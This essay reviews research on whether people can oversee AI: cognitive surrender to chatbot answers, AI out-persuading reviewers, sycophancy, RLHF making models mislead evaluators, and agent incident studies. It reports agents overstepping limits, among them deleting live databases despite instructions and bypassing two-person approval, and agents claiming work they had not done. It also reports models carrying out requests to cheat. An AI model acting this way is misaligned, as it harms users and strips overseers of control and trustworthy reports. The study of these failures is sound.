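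An organisation may not notice the problem for years. Like the automated plants Bainbridge described, it may rely on senior staff who learned the work by doing it themselves and can catch errors that newer colleagues miss. The quality of the work might stay high until those people retire.

### A study that could settle it

None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether AI weakens their judgement of its work. Colonoscopy would be a good place to start, because hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas. If a large group of hospitals introduced AI at different, randomly chosen times, researchers could compare doctors who had started using it with doctors who hadn't yet, during the same months and with similar workloads.

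Programming would need a longer study, since the main concern is what newcomers fail to learn. Companies could randomly assign new and experienced programmers either to use AI freely or to work without it one workday a week. Keeping a group away from AI altogether would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Every six months for three years, the programmers would take two tests and be paid more for better results. In one they would write code without AI, and in the other they would look for known errors in an AI's code, using all their usual tools. If the people who used AI freely got worse at writing code but stayed just as good at finding errors, they would have given up a skill they didn't need. If they got worse at both, the skills are probably connected. Newcomers who never became good at finding errors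 would be an example of never-skilling. Finally, everyone could practise without AI for a month and retake the tests. A quick recovery would suggest that people had lost a habit or were merely rusty.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin found a difference of 0.74, which would take about 30 people per group. The improved fractions experiment found 0.20, which would take 400. People also drop out. Dahmani and Bohbot, who hadn't planned a follow-up, could retest only 13 of their 50 drivers after three years, and at that rate a study would have to start with more than 1,500 people per group to finish with 400.

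## Whether people can judge the work of a system that knows more than they do

Practice can preserve a skill, but it doesn't help someone judge work that she could never have done herself. A driver can tell that cruise control has failed because she knows what speed she set and can feel the car slowing down. A homeowner who hires an electrician can see that the lights come on, but even if she watches him work all day, she can't tell whether the wiring behind the wall is safe.

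A person can miss an error because she doesn't look, or because she looks and doesn't recognise it. Suppose she examines half of an AI agent's work and recognises 90% of the errors in that half. She catches 45% of all errors, and would catch 90% if she examined everything. But if she recognises only 10% of the errors she looks at, examining everything raises the share she catches from 5% to 10%. Rules, reminders and bonuses can increase how much she examines, but not how well she recognises errors.

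Experiments with chatbots can involve both problems, and it isn't always obvious which one they are measuring.

### Adopting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

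Some participants had a chatbot built into the survey, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the results were:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

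People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a problem, such as the arithmetic, and keeps thinking about the rest.

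Another experiment tested whether people would do better with a reason to check. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both.

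People with pay and feedback tried harder at everything, but there is no sign that this reduced the harm done by the chatbot's wrong answers. That makes the improvement less impressive. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot, and 64.2% of the group with pay and feedback got it right, compared with 42.4% of the others. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the first group and about 12 in the second, though the difference between those drops could easily be chance.

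### How much of this is surrender

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. We can roughly estimate its real effect. Being set to give wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all questions, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it made no difference when nobody consulted it, then on the questions where people did, it lowered accuracy by

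14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

So in perhaps a quarter of those cases, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one. In many of the others, people may have thought of 10 cents themselves, asked the chatbot and taken its agreement as confirmation. They would still have failed to check the answer, but they wouldn't have given up reasoning that would have led them to the right one.

Shaw and Nave also inferred what people were thinking from their answers. They counted people as surrendering whenever they followed a wrong answer from the chatbot, and as offloading when they rejected it and got the question right. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and made a mistake would count as having surrendered. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which suggests that some of the others checked the answer and failed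 to see the error.

Another objection is that deferring to a chatbot on such questions is usually sensible. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites 2023 results from Hagendorff and colleagues, in which people got 38% of 150 questions of the same kind right and ChatGPT-4 got 96%. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't always irrational. Their chatbot was wrong far more often than a normal one would be, so the experiments show how people react to wrong answers but not how often these will mislead them in practice.

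It's also unclear whether we need the term "cognitive surrender". A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, treats it as an example of automation bias. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to specific errors, while surrender is a broader tendency to stop thinking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) defends the distinction on the grounds that generative AI appears to reduce what students retain, while calculators and search engines didn't. That may justify separate terms when discussing education. But Shaw and Nave measured people following a system's wrong advice, which is automation bias.

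### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

Anyone who can add can check the answer to the bat-and-ball question. The questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) are much harder to check by reasoning. The researchers asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and picked ones that the AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

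In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining. Their results were:

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declined to answer | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 37.7 | 73.5 |

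On these figures, people with AI lost about six cents per question, at least twice as much as people without it. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined more often than they did without reminders, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and they could reasonably expect a chatbot to know more about films than they did. More advanced models often answered the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments also compared AI help only with no help, so a confident friend with the wrong answer might have had the same effect.

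The results show that people who can't check an AI's answers can calibrate their trust only if they know which subjects it is bad at, and they couldn't learn this from its answers. More effort would help only if it led them to decline more often.

### Arguing with the reviewer

Unlike cruise control, an AI agent can respond when a person objects to what it does or decides to switch it off, and it may be better at arguing than that person.

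*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, then rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters had researched the topics in advance and could win large bonuses.

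The debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the proposal than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI models moved them another 4.6 points. Debaters who practised against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a debater.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made around 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when claims were inaccurate, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated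 to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

Few people could check 37 claims during a conversation. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take over an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A reviewer would be in a similar position if an agent answered her objection with a page of reasons.

The AI was also better than the human persuaders at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. This matters for reviewing an AI's work because a reviewer who has found an error also starts out opposed to the AI's position.

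But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether AI could influence the people who audit it, though they mention the risk. Policy proposals seldom have a right answer, and nobody asked the participants to look for errors. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, which a company wouldn't normally tell its coding agent to do. A reviewer can run the code or open the source document, and one failed test should count for more than 37 claims.

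The effect on people's opinions mostly faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That would help little if a reviewer had been persuaded to approve a payment, because she would have approved it before the effect faded.

Researchers could directly test whether an agent can persuade reviewers to drop valid objections. They would give reviewers work with known errors and wait for them to object. The agent would then defend its work to half of the reviewers and say nothing to the others. The test should also include mistaken objections to correct work, since a good defence ought to make people withdraw those. Persuasion would be a problem for supervision if it also made them withdraw valid ones.

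### Agreeing with the reviewer

People often test what an AI says by disagreeing and seeing whether it changes its answer. They learn little from this if the AI tends towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth.

Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but still rated the flattering AI more highly. If people judge AI the same way at work, they may prefer an assistant that doesn't correct them.

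More recently, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compared how often models gave in to users on puzzles they could reliably solve and on puzzles they couldn't. On the hardest type of puzzle, models gave in to the user in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) when they could solve it, and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) when they couldn't. The models that gave in therefore usually had no reliable answer of their own and faced a user who sounded sure, rather than knowing the answer and dropping it to please someone.

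An AI's agreement is therefore worth least on the questions where people most need a second opinion. Suppose a user is equally likely to be right or wrong when she corrects an AI, and it accepts all her good corrections. If it also accepts 3.5% of her bad ones, its agreement raises the probability that she is right from 50% to

1 / (1 + 0.035) ≈ 97%.

If it accepts 35.5% of her bad corrections, the probability rises to only about 74%. She sees the same polite concession either way.

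Two of the models stopped giving in on these puzzles, and solved nearly all of them, when allowed to reason for as long as possible. More capable models may therefore be less sycophantic on the same questions, but people will also bring them harder ones. No people took part in this test, so it can't show how often a model's agreement misleads anyone.

### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made them better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks, and evaluators accepted more wrong answers. This is early evidence for part of the training loop that worried Mitchell and colleagues.

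This can happen even if the evaluators never become careless. Take an invented example, in which 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. Ten of the errors are obvious, and a reviewer catches nine of them. The other ten are hard to see, and she catches one. The developer then trains the model on her judgements, which removes most of the errors that she can see:

| | Before training | After training |
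|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 2 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 10 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 50% | 23% |

The model has improved from 20 errors to 12. The reviewer is as careful and skilled as before, but the share of errors she catches has fallen by more than half. Wen and colleagues' result is worse, because their models became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

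The companies' methods have changed since 2024, but a newer study suggests models may still leave out things users would rather not hear. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models business statistics that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. For example, firms that adopt an AI tool might do better because they were already well run.

The models gave proper warnings about cause and effect in 91.7–100% of responses to requests for academic scrutiny, depending on the model, but in 6.7–18.3% of responses to requests for practical advice. Only one of the 200 responses to requests for a recommendation or a rationale included a proper warning.

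Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution. This is plausible because Sharma and colleagues found earlier that people tend to rate answers more highly when the answers match their expectations. But the experiment didn't compare models with different training. A model might also leave out the warnings because most business advice in its training data leaves them out.

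### When checking is easier than doing

The case for optimism is that people can often check work they couldn't do themselves. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 needs 23 divisions if she tries the prime numbers in order. If an AI gives the answer as 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication, and so could someone who had no idea how to look for it.

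People can partly check a lot of useful work that they couldn't do themselves. A homeowner who can't design a heating system can still read a thermometer, and a manager who can't write a database query can compare the total it produces with last month's accounts. In these cases a more capable AI is no harder to supervise, because people are checking the result rather than the method.

But a check like this covers only what it measures, so the thermometer doesn't detect carbon monoxide. It's usually easier to confirm that something works than that nothing is wrong with it, since a single example can reveal an error but can't rule out all of them. The programmers who missed silent errors also had easy checks available, but had to think of them first.

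Shaw and Nave's questions are a useful test of how much easy checking helps, because their answers take much less work to check than to find. With pay and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. People may therefore need a prompt to check even when checking is easy.

An explanation can help if it makes the answer easy to check. If an AI says that a tenant can't end her lease before June and names the clause, she can read the clause. If it gives her three paragraphs on tenancy law instead, she has more to evaluate. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments explained its wrong answers, and most people who consulted it followed those answers anyway. The experiments had no version without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped a little or made things worse. Hackenburg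 and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about long explanations, because people were more persuaded when they were given more claims, whether or not the claims were true.

A capable AI can also point out weaknesses in its own work. In Okumura's experiment, a one-sentence request to the models to reconsider their practical advice in terms of cause and effect restored the warnings in 71.4–100% of cases. A company could add such a request to every prompt so that managers wouldn't have to think of it.

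However, all six of Okumura's scenarios called for doubt, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have raised the same doubts about solid evidence. If they would, people would learn to ignore their warnings, as they do with an alarm that is usually false. The experiment also didn't test whether managers would act on the warnings.

### Old failures and new ones

Someone who accepts 10 cents as the price of the ball could have checked it with one addition. Accepting the answer without checking it is automation bias in a new setting. People also stop saying "I don't know", which is probably closely related. A driver using a navigation aid likewise doesn't say she doesn't know the way, even when the route is wrong.

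Bainbridge described the problem of being unable to judge work better than one's own, which patients have always had with their doctors. It differs from automation bias because a person can be attentive and sceptical and still have no way to find the error. AI makes the problem much more common, since anyone with a phone can now get a legal opinion they can't evaluate, and the system giving it has no professional licence to lose.

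People have always talked their colleagues out of good objections, but being talked out of one by an automated system would be a new kind of human failure. We don't yet know how often an AI agent can do this to a reviewer who can test its work.

The case for calling sycophancy new is stronger. A navigation aid won't show a closed bridge as open because the driver insists it is, but a sycophantic AI will agree with a user's mistake, and the user then takes that agreement as independent support. This differs from automation bias, in which a person accepts the system's mistake.

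Training a system on approval creates a new kind of problem, because the reviewer can start missing more errors without changing how she works. Her employer could watch her all day and find nothing wrong. Only an expert or a test that played no part in the training could show that she now catches 23% of the errors instead of 50%.

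## New failures when people delegate goals

People who review an agent's work usually see it before it takes effect, but they may not if they give the agent a goal and let it choose the steps. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. He couldn't have prevented this by reviewing more carefully, because he had nothing to review until the agent had paid.

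In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected this incident and 694 others to see how failures between people and AI change as the AI does more on its own.

### 695 incidents

The study used two public collections of reported AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, with 3,754 records between them. It searched for known agent products, an "agentic" tag and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, it checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695. It also checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents.

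Two of the researchers sorted the incidents by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in everything the system did, as in a chat. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and the user delegated the task, approved proposals or looked at the results. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, so the low-autonomy incidents show what the same failures looked like before people delegated whole tasks.

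They also identified 12 failure modes, and one incident could involve several of them:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
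| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it has consequences | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention | Someone tries to stop it and can't | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
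| Behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | A permission outlives or outgrows its purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Dependency | People come to rely on it for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 |

All 12 occurred at both levels, but they took different forms.

### Three failures at low and high autonomy

When AI has little autonomy, an undetected error is usually in something a person can read. Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. When AI has a lot of autonomy, an error can go straight into use. A website-building agent from Lovable reversed an access check, so the code blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170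 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Readers of the Deloitte report could look up its references, but the people whose records leaked had probably never seen the code.

Apple's software once condensed BBC alerts about a darts semi-final into a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final had taken place. Nobody could check the notification before it was sent. There was almost as little time to intervene when a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even someone watching the screen might not have understood what was happening before it was over. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete the database. Limiting the token to managing domains would have been a better safeguard than relying on someone to react in nine seconds.

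AI systems can also keep permissions after the reason for granting them has ended. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 collections of code after their owners had made them private. An agent can use old permissions to take actions as well as to disclose information. When Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, the agent inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

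In the high-autonomy failures, the system changed or broke something, while in the low-autonomy ones it gave people information that was wrong or that they shouldn't have had. Low-autonomy systems can still cause harm. A chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was a real person and gave him an address, and he died while trying to get there.

### Why the counts are not rates

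Fifty-four of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention happened at high autonomy, nine times as many as at low autonomy. This doesn't establish that agents are more dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each kind of system. If people had equally many low- and high-autonomy sessions, the high-autonomy ones led to about half as many reported incidents per session (242 incidents in total, against 453), but if there were ten low-autonomy sessions for every high-autonomy one, they led to more than five times as many per session.

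The collections also contain mainly what journalists reported. Journalists write about an agent that deletes a database, but a company that catches a bad change before release has no reason to tell anyone. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so part of the contrast is between older and newer products. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the size of the counts. For example, the collections include five high-autonomy cases of dependency, one of them the 2016 Tesla crash, but this doesn't show that agents rarely make people dependent, because a programmer who slowly forgets how to debug doesn't appear in an incident database.

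Their finding that agents needed no new category is also weaker than it sounds, because the categories are so broad that a new kind of failure could easily fit an old one. They developed the categories from a random 200 incidents, roughly 130 of which would have been low-autonomy, and merged categories that seemed to describe the same breakdown. "Boundary violation" covers both an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot and an agent that published a hostile post about a volunteer who had rejected its code.

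They acknowledge this and say that a collection dominated by autonomous agents might have led to different categories. Researchers could test this by giving the 242 high-autonomy incidents to people who had seen neither the other incidents nor the existing list. If these people produced much the same categories, the finding would be more convincing.

Most of the 12 modes also describe what the system did or which controls it lacked, rather than how a person failed. For example, when a database is deleted in nine seconds, the person at the screen has not necessarily done anything wrong.

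### What experienced users notice

Incident databases leave out most everyday trouble. Mittal, Neville and colleagues looked for it in 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026 (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026). They included cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected, but not cases in which it wasn't capable of the task. They identified 23 kinds of failure by reading posts and using a language model to search for anything they had missed.

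Their software then found at least one of these failures in 4,367 posts. The most common complaint, at 15% of reported failures, was that agents kept running without making progress. Users also reported that agents ignored instructions (13%), departed from the expected course of the work (12%), and claimed to have done work they hadn't (10%). One user discovered that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

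The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across all 23 kinds, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 for seriousness, while the AI being wrong about which tools it has, such as claiming it can't send e-mail when it can, scored 1.83.

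This pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on users to spot problems, but it comes from opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured which failures people missed. Unfamiliarity may also have made some failures seem both worse and harder to notice, which would explain part of the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. Only 5 of 17 people had experienced a bypassed security control, and only 1 of 14 had experienced a leak of private information. People can also report only the failures they noticed, so agents working for several of the other 13 could have leaked private information without their knowing.

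Participants' memories were also a poor guide to the failures they had experienced. Only 36 could describe a specific failure of their own before reading any scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. A company that asks its staff what goes wrong with agents could therefore get a very incomplete answer. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

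When participants suggested longer-term fixes, they most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of suggestions). This may help with misunderstandings, but an agent can still do what its instructions forbid. A company founder had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted his live database anyway. A Meta director repeatedly told another agent to stop deleting her e-mails, but it had deleted more than 200 by the time she got to her computer and ended the program herself. Someone who types "don't touch the live data" may feel as safe as if she had removed the agent's access. Cruise control doesn't create this confusion, because a driver sets its speed with a control instead of giving it instructions that it might not follow.

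### Cheating through a vague goal

Some people may prefer a vague goal because they don't want to spell out what they are asking for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people saw ten die rolls and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. The true rolls added up to 35, so reporting only sixes would earn someone an extra 25 cents.

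In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it for them. The share who were honest, or asked the program to be honest, depended on how they gave their instructions:

| Method | Honest |
|---|---:|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
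| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but with the dial she can ask for profit and let the program produce the false report. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first study.

Probably fewer people wanted to cheat than the 15% honesty rate suggests. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have chosen the honest setting 14% of the time. People may also have picked a middle setting because a balance sounded reasonable. The researchers got similar results with different labels on the dial, which makes a simple misreading less likely but doesn't remove the bias from having six dishonest settings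 and only one honest one.

People usually instruct AI agents in words, so a more relevant experiment is one in which 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as when people wrote explicit rules. Outside raters put the share at 40%. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than humans (85.0%). The very low honesty seen with the dial didn't carry over to ordinary written instructions. It might return if people gave an agent a vaguer task, such as improving a restaurant's online ratings.

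Humans and AI models differed much more in how often they refused. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice game. Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are old, so we can't use these percentages for current agents. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. But a developer would have to foresee each kind of cheating to ban it this way, and a dishonest user has no reason to add the ban.

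People have long used other people for the same purpose. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least money away. Delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative, as the paper's title indicates, so the effect depends on the situation. The bigger danger may be that a manager who replaces an employee with an AI agent loses someone who might have refused.

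### Supervising many agents

Unlike Bainbridge's bored operators, someone supervising several agents can have too much to look at. If each agent works for *w* minutes on its own and then needs *a* minutes of attention, one person can keep up with at most

(w + a) / a

agents. Researchers who study the control of several robots or drones call this number the fan-out. With 20 minutes of work and 5 minutes of attention, it is five agents. If the person also needs 3 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, it falls to three and a half.

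Faster agents don't necessarily help. If each agent finishes in 5 minutes instead of 20 and still needs 5 minutes of attention, the person can supervise only two. In both cases she reviews 12 pieces of work an hour without a break. She can get more done only by spending less time on each piece, so faster agents put pressure on her to check less.

In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people who ran several coding agents at once said they would be comfortable supervising about 2.6 of them with ordinary tools, and 4.0 with a tool for coordinating and monitoring them. This suggests that better design can make agents easier to supervise, but people who feel comfortable can still miss errors.

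*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. In a survey of 1,488 American workers, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026).

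In Isarta's *Brain Fry*, people rated their productivity on a five-point scale at 3.3 with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. That drop is less dramatic than the one in Fortune (2026), which reported that productivity "plummeted" among people who used four or more tools. Isarta's last group still felt more productive than people with one tool. These are self-ratings, and people with four or more tools may have had harder jobs to begin with. The number of tools also doesn't show how many agents someone used, since a person could run ten agents in one tool.

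The evidence on longer-term harm conflicts. Isarta reports that AI use didn't appear to increase burnout in this survey and that the fatigue went away when people took a break. But The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company that found burnout and weaker decision-making along with higher productivity. Both could be right, since the survey covered many employers and the study covered only one.

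For now, many organisations limit reviewers' workload by not letting agents run for long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. This may be because the second system gave better signs of which cases were doubtful. If so, a company that wants to reduce its reviewers' workload should consider more than accuracy when choosing an agent.

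We know less about agents that run for longer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could leave the agents alone and check the work afterwards. Even experts can be slow to find out what a large group of agents has done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier.

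Boredom and overload can both make someone miss a fault, but a bored operator may benefit from an extra task that keeps her involved, while an overloaded reviewer needs fewer tasks. The same person can have both problems if her agents run all morning without needing her and then, like Waymo's cars in the power cut, all ask for help at once.

### Blame for the nearest person

A supervisor who can't keep up may still get the blame. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that the person in a complex automated system can bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions.

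Requiring human approval can put someone in this position. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes they made with AI. Suppose a senior engineer receives 40 such changes a day and needs 15 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take ten hours. If she has only two, she can spend three minutes on each, but her name is still on all 40 approvals. Approval fatigue would make her checks worse, but even without it she wouldn't have enough time to do them properly.

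*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that agents can do more, and do it faster, than the person legally responsible for them can control, and that the gap grows when one person is responsible for many agents. Using other agents as monitors doesn't fully solve this, because the monitors are exposed to the same risks and can identify a problem without preventing it.

The nearest person can still be at fault. A reviewer shares the responsibility if she approves a harmful action without looking, provided she had enough time, could see what the agent was about to do and could stop it. If she lacked any of these, more of the responsibility lies with whoever set up the system. In the PocketOS case, if a company disciplined the employee who started the task but left the token in place, the next employee would face the same danger.

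We can't tell from the incident databases how often people get the wrong share of the blame. Wang and colleagues found that the databases don't record whether anyone could have stopped the agent or undone the result, so it's hard to judge what the person could have done.

### Which failures are new

We can sort these failures into three groups by how closely they resemble older ones. In the first, people make a familiar mistake and agents increase the harm. In the second, a familiar human weakness appears in a form that older safeguards may not address. The third has no clear precedent in people's dealings with machines or with each other.

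| Failure | Closest older example | What agents change | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a result to avoid asking for the cheating | A manager who doesn't want to know how staff met a target | Machines may refuse less often | Old, larger effects |
| Leaving access in place too long | A former employee whose key card still works | An agent can act on the access within seconds | Old, larger effects |
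| Blaming the nearest person | Blaming a crew's "complacency" for an accident | One person may answer for more work than she can check | Old, larger effects |
| Supervising too much at once | An operator with too many alarms | She has to read and judge finished work | Old, new form |
| Treating an instruction as a limit | A "keep out" sign on an unlocked door | Requests and prohibitions go into the same prompt | Old, new form |
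| Treating agents' agreement as independent evidence | Advisers who all read the same newspaper | Copies of one model can share the same blind spot | Old, new form |
| Missing more errors because of what other reviewers approved | None that is close | Training can spread one group's oversights to everyone | No clear precedent |

The row about agreement matters because companies may use one agent to check another. Suppose each agent misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, 10% do, and the person in charge still sees two approvals.

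*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of agents produce entirely new categories of failure, meaning failures that a single agent can't have. Agents can misunderstand each other, for example, or reinforce each other's mistakes, but groups of people do the same. These failures occur between agents, and they become human failures only when someone relies on the result, for example by treating agreement among agents as proof.

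The failure in the last row of the table is the most likely to be new. Employees have always learned which mistakes their boss overlooks, but that mainly affects that boss. An agent trained on the approval of thousands of people could learn which mistakes they overlook, then make those mistakes when working for a careful reviewer, although nobody has yet shown this in an agent that people use.

Wang and colleagues think another new kind of failure is most likely to appear when agents act for people with conflicting interests. None of their 695 incidents involved such a conflict. A person might let an agent negotiate the price of a house without knowing that the agent's developer earns a commission from the seller. People have had the same problem with human estate agents, but they could ask the estate agent who was paying.
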